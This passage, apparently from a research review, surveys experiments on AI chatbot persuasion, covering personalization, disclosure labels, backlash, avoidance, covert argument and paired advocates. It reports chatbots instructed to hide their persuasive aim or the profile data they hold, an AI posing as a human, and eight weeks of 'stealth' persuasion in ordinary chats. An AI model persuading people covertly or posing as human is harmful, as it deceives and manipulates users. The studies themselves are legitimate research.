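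In a separate count that includes the direction of change, six people who debated the personalized chatbot moved so far that they and the chatbot effectively swapped sides, compared with one who debated the standard chatbot. This hints that personalization might have helped, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

The chatbots changed position more than the people did. After each debate, Jiang and colleagues had the model rate its own agreement with the proposition. The standard chatbot had moved 1.19 points towards the person's side, and the personalized chatbot 1.48 points. The researchers conclude that personalization amplifies this shift, but a rough test based on the averages and spread of scores gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance.

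This tendency to give way may help explain why the debates moved people so little. A chatbot that starts out arguing against GPS trackers and ends up conceding half the case puts less pressure on people than one instructed to persuade them. It also gives them less to resist, so even if none of these people had hardened their views, we would learn little about how people react to an AI that uses their profile and doesn't concede.

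### Did anyone feel targeted?

The effects on attitudes don't show whether people found personalized arguments intrusive, and the surveys in these experiments mostly asked about other things. After the debates, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the proposition and whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Argyle and colleagues asked how persuasive the message felt, who people thought had created it, and whether AI worried or excited them. They also asked about respect for political opponents, which the messages mostly didn't change.

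Jiang and colleagues came a little closer by asking people how offensive and how "sycophantic", or overly agreeable, the chatbot's responses were. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the standard chatbot 4.6 for sycophancy on average and the personalized one 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an agreeable chatbot can still make people feel watched, and none of these questions measured whether people felt singled out or manipulated.

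Dropout offers some indirect evidence. In the first election-denial experiment, among people who used a chat window, 15.1% left the information-tailored dialogue early and 12.6% left the values-tailored one, compared with 6.9% when the AI just called their claim false. But people seem to have left for reasons that had little to do with being argued with, since in the second experiment 14.1% left the tailored dialogue and 14.9% left the chat about cats and dogs. Among chat-window users in the first experiment, tailoring to values did not drive away more people than tailoring to information.

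People also had little chance to notice the personalization. Argyle and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to mention the personal characteristics it was given. In the values-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo was told not to "make it obvious" that it knew the person's values. These experiments therefore mainly test hidden personalization, which people can't easily resent because they don't detect it.

Visible personalization could have a different effect. Maria might accept the argument about children's air in a leaflet but reject it if the chatbot began by mentioning her age and her child. Research on older forms of targeting suggests that people can react badly when a message seems to have reached them because of their race, particularly if they feel unfairly judged. Tailoring seems less likely to cause this reaction, because a person who has just explained her reasons expects the reply to address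 them. However, this is a guess, and none of these experiments compared how intrusive personalization and tailoring felt.

An experiment could test whether people resist a personalized argument more when they know what the AI knew about them. Researchers would give everyone the same kind of personalized argument, tell a randomly chosen half beforehand what the AI knew about them, and measure anger and negative thoughts as well as attitudes. A control group that got no persuasive message would show whether the disclosure only made the argument less persuasive or made it backfire.

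## Does it matter if people know that the speaker is an AI, or that it wants to persuade them?

People may have tolerated personalized arguments because they didn't notice the personalization. They may tolerate persuasion by AI for a similar reason. They may not realise that a machine wrote a message they read online, and even someone who knows she is chatting with a machine may take it for a neutral source of information when a campaign has instructed it to change her mind. If the lack of backlash depends on people missing one of these facts, telling them should weaken the AI's effect on their beliefs and might reverse it.

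Telling people that the speaker is an AI is called source disclosure, and telling them that it is trying to change their minds is called intent disclosure. There is more reason to expect intent disclosure to have an effect. According to the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research, people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which summarizes this research, adds that forewarning people can make them argue against the message. Source disclosure could make a message more or less persuasive, since some people think machines are impartial and others think they are unreliable.

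### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

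On average the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. The AI label did change many people's beliefs about who wrote the message. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed it, whereas in the unlabelled group only 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

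The comparison with the human expert is less clear. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, and 1.82 points less among people who believed the label they saw (interval 3.74 less to 0.10 more). Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. People may slightly prefer human authors, but the results are too uncertain to confirm it.

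Gallegos and colleagues needed messages that would persuade, so they chose issues on which few people had firm views. Their study is therefore a poor test of whether committed opponents would use the AI label as a reason to dismiss a message.

### Presenting the AI as a human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people each described a belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The belief was a conspiracy theory for 506 of them and some other claim that experts reject for the rest. Some people were told they were talking to an AI, and others were told it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, with no significant difference between the labels. Making the AI sound more human had no significant effect either.

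The deception only partly worked, however. In the "expert" group, 45% of people later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin told PsyPost that the finding does not mean source effects never matter.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference, in favour of the supposedly human speakers. They recruited 554 British and American adults who disliked the COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory, either as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours.

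Belief fell by 7.1 points in the AI-label group and about 13 in the human-label group, and rose by 0.8 in a control group that chatted about the fire department. People in the AI-label group also rated their partner as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. This counts against the idea that AI persuades people because they think it is impartial. It also bears on backlash, because belief fell in this group even though people felt a greater threat to their freedom.

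The advantage of the human label may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 182. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting, while people as suspicious as those excluded stayed in the AI-label group. If the 87 had lowered their belief by 7 points, the human-label group's average drop would have been about 11 points. If they hadn't moved at all, it would have been just under 9, which is close enough to the AI-label group's 7 that the difference could be chance.

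The topic might also explain the disagreement with Boissin and colleagues, since people may be warier of AI when the subject is their health. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that attitudes to AI had become more negative by the time they collected their data.

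It is also unclear whether people argue differently with an AI. Tomaino and Jung found that they argue back less, but Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference in counterarguing. Boissin and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often people used words that connect arguments.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure together in an experiment with 1,500 British adults on 60 British policy issues. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, a few days before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

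Each person discussed one policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, for two to six rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. They also reused the fact-heavy instruction from those experiments, which tells the model to hide its aim. They presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy".

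One group had the conversation with no disclosure. A second group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person." The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. During their chat, a banner above and below the messages read "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot."

The third group saw the same card with an added warning: "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The warning stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions to persuade them. It also said the chatbot was instructed "not to tell you during the conversation" what it was doing. The banner repeated that the AI chatbot was instructed to change their opinion. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group and no information about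 which disclosure a person had seen.

| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| People who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

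The ratings of manipulation, counterarguing and anger are estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy.

The AI label made almost no difference. After adjusting for starting attitudes, people who saw it moved 0.06 points more than people who saw no disclosure, and the experiment ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without disclosure, 98% identified their partner as an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered having seen a label.

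Adding the intent disclosure to the label reduced persuasion by about half, or 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 issues. The disclosure also raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 points (interval 0.41 to 0.83), though on average people still disagreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them.

### Backlash or caution?

Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them halved its persuasive effect, perhaps because they gave the message less weight, but it did not cause a backfire on average. Their average score still moved towards the chatbot's position, from about 49 points to about 56, whereas a backfire would have lowered it.

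About a fifth of that group didn't remember the disclosure, which could have diluted its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among the people it reached. If those people would otherwise have moved 13 points, like the rest of the AI-label group, they still moved 4 or 5 points in the chatbot's direction.

More people probably did end up with lower scores after the disclosure, but a smaller average effect would produce that result in noisy data. The paper's statistical model implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If these changes followed a bell curve, about 27% of people would have moved away from the chatbot's position without the disclosure and 38% with it, even if nobody backlashed.

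The average might still hide a backfire among people who already opposed the policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked whether the disclosure made opponents especially angry or argumentative, and found no significant sign of it. They didn't report attitude change separately for opponents, so we can't rule out that this group became more opposed on average.

The signs of reactance were mixed. People who had seen the warning counterargued more, both in their heads and in the chat. But their anger stayed near the bottom of the scale and was only 0.13 points higher than with the label alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without any disclosure, so they were arguing with the chatbot rather than rushing to get away from it.

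They did turn against the campaign. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organizations that use them. Disparaging the speaker is one response that reactance theory predicts. A campaign could therefore win some support for its policy while damaging its reputation.

More caution isn't always better. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the disclosure mostly made people discount true information. They may have been right, since an advocate can give a lopsided picture by selecting accurate facts. But we can't tell from this experiment whether people discount a dishonest chatbot more than an honest one.

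### Why did a similar warning do so little in *Just the facts*?

When Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned people about the AI's aim, its effect on conspiracy beliefs didn't detectably weaken. The interval around that result is just wide enough to include a halving of the effect, so the contrast with the British experiment is less clear than it seems. Still, *Just the facts* puts the probability that the warned group kept at least half of the effect at 97% or more, which suggests that the warning reduced the effect less than it did in the British experiment.

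The wording seems the most likely reason for the difference. Costello and colleagues added one sentence to instructions that still called the AI neutral. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their British participants a card and a permanent banner, and told them that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose. That last detail could account for much of the effect, because it gives people a reason to distrust the speaker as well as notice its aim. But they tested these elements together, so they can't separate their effects.

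They also cite earlier research showing that disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious. Someone who has just described a conspiracy theory and then reads a point-by-point rebuttal hardly needs to be told that it is meant to persuade them. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the British participants had heard that a campaign was behind the chat. Even without the disclosure, they tended to agree that their partner was trying to persuade them, rating this 4.6 out of 7 on average. The disclosure raised the average only to 5.2, yet it halved the effect.

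The topic may also matter. On a policy question, an advocate can give only true facts and still leave out the drawbacks, so people have good reason to be cautious when they learn that it has taken a side. That reason is weaker when the argument is about whether an event happened and a single piece of evidence can be decisive. Differences between the models seem less important, because GPT-4 in the conspiracy experiment and GPT-5.6 Terra in the British one changed people's views by similar amounts when there was no warning. The newer model might still respond differently when people argue back. Showing the British card before a debunking conversation, with and without the line about concealment, would test the wording and topic explanations.

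### An AI that seems to favour the other party

Other people can also cast doubt on a speaker's motives. American politicians of both parties have accused AI models of bias, and Donald Trump has called them "woke". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, first posted February 2026) tested whether such accusations protect people from persuasion or turn them against the message.

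The 2,144 American participants each held a view about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried for three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view, under instructions not to make up evidence or deceive them.

Before the conversation, one group saw no information about bias. A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans in this group read that its training data included a lot of "left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources, and progressive websites", while Democrats read about conservative sources.

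The fourth group got a stronger version that also covered Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he "once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler" and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump. All the facts and photographs were real.

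On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the milder partisan warning (23% less) and 0.86 with the stronger one (28% less). Both warnings also differed significantly from the general caution, so the effect came from the suggestion that the AI was on the other side, not just from the mention of bias. The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed a strongly held view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

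These percentages are probably a little low. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a misconception and had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so part of each drop may be regression to the mean. If 0.2 points of each drop would have happened anyway, the stronger warning removed 34% of the real effect rather than 28%.

Once again, people grew more cautious, but the persuasion did not backfire on average. The stronger warning made them write and argue more, with little sign that they simply dismissed the AI. It did not work significantly better on strong partisans or on people who most distrusted the other party, who would be the most likely to harden their views. It also lowered participants' trust in AI and their willingness to let it challenge their opinions again, which could matter more than the reduction in persuasion if people can choose whether to have the conversation.

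### What disclosure means when two AIs take opposite sides

In paired AI advocacy, a person who watches one AI argue for a congestion charge and another argue against it can see that both are trying to persuade. If disclosure adds little when intent is obvious, a further warning should change little. Neither AI needs to hide its aim, so a disclosure would lack the most damaging part of the British one. In *Just the facts*, the debate label made no detectable difference, though only one AI was arguing.

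People may still give each advocate less weight than they would give an apparently neutral chatbot. If this weakens both advocates' effects by the same proportion, the overall change shrinks but keeps its direction. Suppose one AI alone would move a person 12 points towards the charge, the other would move her 8 points away, and the two effects add up. She ends up 4 points more favourable to the charge. If knowing that both are advocates halves each effect, she ends up 2 points more favourable.

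People's views could move further apart if they discount one AI more than the other. Suppose each AI alone would move anyone 12 points, but people halve the effect of only the one they disagree with. Supporters of the charge would then move 6 points further in favour and opponents 6 points further against, so the gap between them would grow by 12 points. This would be attitude polarization, even though neither AI caused a backfire on its own.

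The British experiment gives some reason to worry about this. In every group, people who initially opposed the policy counterargued more than those who supported it, though the intent disclosure didn't significantly widen that difference. The American warnings suggest that a designer could make the problem worse by presenting one AI as the Democrats' and the other as the Republicans'. People would have less excuse to discount only one side if the same model played both roles and neither role was tied to a party.

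A person who sees two advocates may still not know who wrote the advocates' instructions, whether both are equally capable, or whether someone has told one of them to argue badly. An organizer could make the pair look balanced while favouring one side, so it would be more useful here to disclose how the organizer set up the contest.

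## When do people dig in or avoid the conversation?

Scholars who expect backlash can object that most of these experiments did not create the conditions that should produce it. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge did much to popularize the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their commitments. In their 2006 work, Taber and Lodge expected people to become more entrenched only when an argument is heated and attacks an attitude they hold strongly. An experiment that uses the same policy for everyone will include many people who hardly care about it. Yamil Velez, who trained at Stony Brook with Lodge and Taber's work as his guide, writes in his essay *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give their theory the most generous test possible.

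### Attacking the position people care about most

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and write down their position. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, condensed each answer into one sentence and wrote arguments for or against it. The answers covered 66 topics, and no topic made up more than a quarter of them. In the second experiment, 76% of participants had held their position for more than four years. Participants in that experiment rated their certainty at 96 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for an issue they followed without a strong opinion.

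In the first two experiments, people read four short arguments against their position, four in favour, or two of each, and typed their thoughts about each one. The researchers asked some of them to judge the arguments fairly. They told others not to worry about accuracy and to consider what each statement meant to them given their beliefs. This second instruction should make motivated reasoning more likely.

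The third experiment used a whole paragraph of strong but civil disagreement. For the fourth, Velez and Liu told the model to write something "emotionally charged" that "directly attacks what the person said". A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". The fifth experiment compared a civil paragraph with a hostile one.

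| Experiment | People | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Short civil arguments | No clear change in strength; certainty down 0.88 points out of 100 in one comparison |
| 2 | 1,137 | Short civil arguments | No clear change in strength; certainty down 0.05 to 0.18 points on a nine-point scale |
| 3 | 2,000 | Civil paragraph | Strength down 0.51 points on a seven-point scale; no change in certainty |
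| 4 | 2,017 | Hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend the position up 0.19; willingness to bear costs for it up 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 in total | Civil paragraph | Willingness to defend down 0.22; willingness to bear costs up 0.09 (not significant) |
| 5 | | Hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend down 0.02 (not significant); willingness to bear costs up 0.20 |

The figures for the last three experiments count everyone recruited, including some people in the third who were later excluded by quality checks. In those three experiments, the comparison group read an unrelated text. In the first two, it read arguments for its own position, so people who read opposing arguments might have seemed less certain only because the supportive arguments had made the comparison group more certain. Velez and Liu checked this in the second experiment and found that the people who read opposing arguments had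 become less certain.

They call the increases in the last two experiments attitude polarization. Here they count as backfire effects, because people who read an attack on one position ended up more committed to it than people who read something unrelated.

People did argue against the civil arguments, but they did not become more committed to their own positions. In the first experiment, about 25% of people's responses disparaged the arguments when all four opposed their position, compared with 9% when all four supported it. In the third experiment, the most politically knowledgeable people moved further towards the opposing argument than the least knowledgeable did, although according to motivated reasoning theory they should have resisted best.

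### A scale with no room at the top

In the first experiment, average certainty before the arguments was already 97 out of 100, and 71% of people had chosen 100. The average could therefore rise by at most three points, even if the arguments strengthened everyone's conviction. This ceiling makes moderation easier to detect than backfire. Suppose two people both start at 100, and an argument strengthens one person's conviction but lowers the other's rating to 90. The scale can't show the first change, so the average falls by five points. Some of the small drops in certainty in the first two experiments could have come about this way.

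The same problem affects other studies. A conspiracy believer who starts at 100 can't give a higher rating afterwards. So although conversations also lowered belief among the most committed believers, some of them may have become more convinced without their ratings showing it.

Velez and Liu therefore tested new measures on 338 people before the fourth experiment and kept two. One measured how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. The other, which they call attitude extremity, measured what sacrifices people would make to support their position. Only about 13% scored the maximum on willingness to defend, and fewer than 1% did on attitude extremity.

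Because both the tone and the measures changed between the third and fourth experiments, the fifth is the best test of whether tone matters. Its results only partly fit the summary that civil arguments moderate people and vitriolic ones entrench them. The hostile paragraph again made people more willing to bear costs, but this time it did not make them more willing to defend the position.

The direct comparison between the two paragraphs is also weaker than it looks. Willingness to defend was 0.20 points higher after the hostile paragraph than after the civil one, and the difference in willingness to bear costs was 0.11 points. If the three groups were about the same size, the standard errors of these differences are roughly 0.09 and 0.07. The first difference is then just statistically significant, but it comes almost entirely from the civil paragraph lowering the score. The second could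 be chance.

People who have just read an insult may volunteer to make a speech about their original view because they want to answer back, not because they hold it more strongly. Velez and Liu reasonably treat willingness to act and make sacrifices as signs of a stronger attitude, but anger at the writer could produce the same answers. A follow-up a few weeks later would help separate the two, since anger at a stranger's paragraph should fade faster than a real change in conviction.

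Velez and Liu conclude that backfire is possible but uncommon, and that it requires both a strongly held attitude and a hostile argument. They don't think their results support the strong version of motivated reasoning, in which merely mentioning a political topic stirs up feelings that bias all the thinking that follows. If that version were right, the civil arguments should have made people dig in too. They suggest that people may reciprocate the tone of an argument, becoming more open when it is respectful and responding aggressively when it is aggressive.

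Later work with conversations fits the results for civil arguments. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint covering housing, immigration and economic policy, researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they raised it. A ceiling effect might again explain part of this difference, because an AI that agrees with people who are already confident has little room to make them more so.

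### Sarcasm and bossiness

A rude argument might also spoil the conversation without making anyone hold their view more firmly. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested this in July and August 2023 with 3,303 people from the United States and Britain, according to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument to each person's political view. The researchers varied whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful or sarcastic, whether it showed any willingness to compromise, and whether its supposed author belonged to a party. Participants replied, and three people graded the replies.

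A respectful tone raised the chance of a high-quality reply by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6 and willingness to compromise by 5. When all the favourable features were present, 47% of replies were constructive, compared with 24% without them. Party made little difference, though arguments from people with no party did best.

None of this shifted people's core political views much in either direction. The experiment supports Velez's idea that people reply in the tone used with them, but it doesn't show that sarcasm causes a backfire effect. Sarcasm is also milder than telling people that their most important belief is absurd, and people didn't necessarily hold these beliefs strongly.

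Reactance can appear over much smaller matters. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine everyday choices, such as eating a burger and fries or watering plants with a hosepipe. Participants clicked a prepared message that told a chatbot their plan, and the chatbot advised against it in one of three styles. In the direct style, it wrote sentences like "You should not use a hosepipe." In the polite style, it asked whether they might consider a watering can. The third style was written as if the chatbot had let its disapproval slip out by accident, with hesitations and a hasty correction.

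The direct chatbot made people angrier than the polite one did, made them feel that their freedom was more threatened, and left them with weaker intentions to follow its advice. The chatbot that made slips also provoked reactance, but people found it more persuasive, funnier, and more engaging than the direct one.

Cox and colleagues measured reactions to advice about imaginary decisions. Everyone received some advice, so the experiment can't show whether the direct chatbot backfired, but it is one of the few chatbot studies to measure reactance directly.

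People described the polite chatbot as boring, which was its own drawback. A bored participant in a paid study carries on to the end, but someone at home can close the chat.

### People who never start talking

The easiest way to resist a persuasive chatbot is not to talk to it, but most survey experiments can't detect this avoidance because participants have agreed to take part for money. People who would dislike the conversation may never sign up, or may put up with it for the fee.

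Chen and colleagues included this problem in their 2025 comparison of chatbots with campaign advertising. They divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, following the political scientist John Zaller. If people who never have the conversation don't change their views, then

average change among everyone contacted = share who have the conversation × average change among those who do.

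Survey experiments mostly estimate the last term, and the share can be tiny. In the 2026 American midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one used by Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who said he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

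*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average change among all the voters contacted would be 0.17 points.

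Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science, reports an even lower figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI. The number is third-hand and deserves little weight on its own, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

Low reply rates don't prove that people were resisting an AI. Voters leave many texts unanswered because they are busy or never read them, and many would also ignore a text from a human volunteer. To measure avoidance of AI, a campaign would have to send comparable voters the same invitation, varying only whether it offered a chat with a person or an AI.

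In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) also criticize the field's reliance on enforced exposure. They asked people in the United States and Britain to name an issue, then imagine a human campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about it. They report that people judged outreach more negatively when it tried to persuade them, and also when it came from an AI. People might plausibly avoid outreach they judge this way, though those who disapprove of an imagined message may not ignore a real one.

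People may also become less willing to talk after a conversation, as they did after DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about partisan bias. A chatbot could persuade someone once but lose the chance to do so again.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot

An AI could avoid refusals by arguing covertly in conversations people started for other reasons. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried this in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

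Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's position, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the covert argument produced a change of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a change of 21.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Someone asking for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives it no opening to argue about economic policy, and may leave if it raises the subject anyway. Survey experiments assign people to the conversation instead of letting them choose, so they probably overstate the danger to democracies, even if they measure the conversation's effect correctly.

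The small effect in the covert group could mean that covert argument was weak or that the policy rarely came up, and we can't tell which from the covert and open averages alone. Suppose about 9.4% of the covert group had one exchange about the policy, each as persuasive as the open conversation, and nobody else in the group discussed it. The average effect would be about 0.034 standard deviations (0.094 × 0.36). It would be the same if everybody in the group discussed the policy but covert argument was less than a tenth as effective as the open conversation.

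The effect of the open conversation also had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the second week, because the conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, roughly as in the largest British experiments on policies, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

The experiment shows that a persuader who waits for people to raise a subject has little overall influence. There was no sign of a general backfire among people whose chatbot kept taking the other side, as the average change was small and in the intended direction. The experiment doesn't measure avoidance directly, since nobody in the covert group had to accept or refuse a political conversation.

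### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Tadepalli thinks that the persuasion seen in experiments doesn't carry over outside the laboratory. He calls the usual experiment "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and the AI can write long, dense messages to people who trust it by default. He looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. The polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a successful late push by Republicans should have led the polls to underestimate Republicans.

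He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering.

This evidence is useful for judging reach but not persuasion. An AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message, so we can learn little about conversations from its failure. If nobody reads an operation's output, we can't tell whether it would have changed readers' minds. The polling error has many possible causes, and a real effect of a fraction of a point would be too small to distinguish from it.

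Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The experiments give little support to that. Civil arguments weakened attitudes that people had chosen as their most important, and strong opponents of legalizing psychedelics moved by almost 15 points after talking to an AI. But people who hold strong beliefs and are also unwilling to talk may still be missing from the data.

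Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, is more cautious in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI can persuade people but calls that the "easy" part and says getting their attention is hard. He also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that partly counts against his conclusion. Once the cost of reaching people is included, they estimate that each persuaded voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. Human campaigners also struggle to get attention, so AI could matter by being cheaper even if most people ignore it.

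Participants signed real petitions in the experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, and gave real money to charity in the study of expert persuaders. These results answer sceptics who think people only move a slider on a survey. But the participants in both studies had signed up for research, so the results don't show how many people would have started the conversation unprompted.

### Experiments that could answer the sceptics

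A better test would randomize the invitation rather than the conversation. Researchers would offer a chat to one random group of voters, leave another alone, and later give both a survey that seems unrelated to the chat. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would include people who refused and capture any annoyance the invitation caused.

With a 1.7% reply rate and a 10-point effect among those who reply, the average difference between the groups would be only 0.17 points. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need close to half a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Election results can't settle the matter either, because they depend on too many other things for such a small effect to be visible.

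A more practical design would invite everyone, then randomly assign half of those who reply to a chatbot that argues and half to one that only chats about something neutral. That would estimate the effect among people who choose to talk, and the reply rate would show how common they are.

Researchers could study people who avoid these conversations by varying the payment. They could offer a random half of potential participants $2 for a political argument with an AI, and offer the rest $20. The larger payment should attract people who would otherwise refuse. If the average persuasive effect is smaller in the $20 group, or reverses among the extra people it attracts, then earlier experiments have avoided backlash because they included only people willing to take part. If the effect stays the same, avoidance mainly limits how many people an AI reaches.

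### What the absence of backlash depends on

Of the conditions for avoiding backlash, civil tone has the best evidence. In two separate experiments, hostile paragraphs about people's most important views backfired on at least one measure, while civil ones mostly weakened those views. The chatbots in the large persuasion experiments were generally civil, and some had instructions not to scold, so those experiments don't show what effect an insulting chatbot would have.

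People who decline to talk to an AI don't hear its arguments. Some of them would probably harden their views if they did, but this is only a suspicion. Others may decline because they are bored or short of time, and nothing suggests that boredom makes people more extreme.

There is less reason to think that people dig in just because an issue is important to them, given how they responded to civil attacks on their core positions. Telling people that the aim was to persuade them also didn't backfire on average in *Just the facts* or in the British experiment on disclosure.

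People might care less about an insult if they know it comes from a machine, or they might resent it more. Velez and Liu told participants about GPT-3's role only in the debriefing, so participants may have imagined a hostile human writer. The hostile paragraphs were also single messages that participants couldn't answer, and none of these experiments put people in a long conversation with an AI that kept insulting what they cared about most.

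## If either side can persuade, what should hearing both do?

Experiments with one-sided dialogues offer some guidance about what paired AI advocacy should do, but several quite different outcomes are compatible with their results.

### Adding two arguments together

Suppose a false rumour spreads through a town that its water company hid a chemical leak. A believer puts the chance that the rumour is true at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 30%, so they are 50 points apart. One AI argues that the rumour is true and another argues that it is false. Each argument alone would move either person 12 points toward its side, about as far as the debunking conversations moved people in the second 2024 conspiracy study.

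If both people give the two arguments equal weight, +12 and −12 cancel, and their ratings stay at 80 and 30. A researcher who looked only at the final ratings might conclude that neither AI could persuade anybody.

Biased assimilation, in which people give more weight to evidence that fits their view, changes the result. If each person gives the unwelcome argument only half weight, as in the congestion charge example, the believer ends at 86 (80 + 12 − 6) and the sceptic at 24 (30 − 12 + 6). The gap grows from 50 points to 62, although neither argument backfired. The case against the rumour, heard alone at half weight, would still have lowered the believer's rating from 80 to 74.

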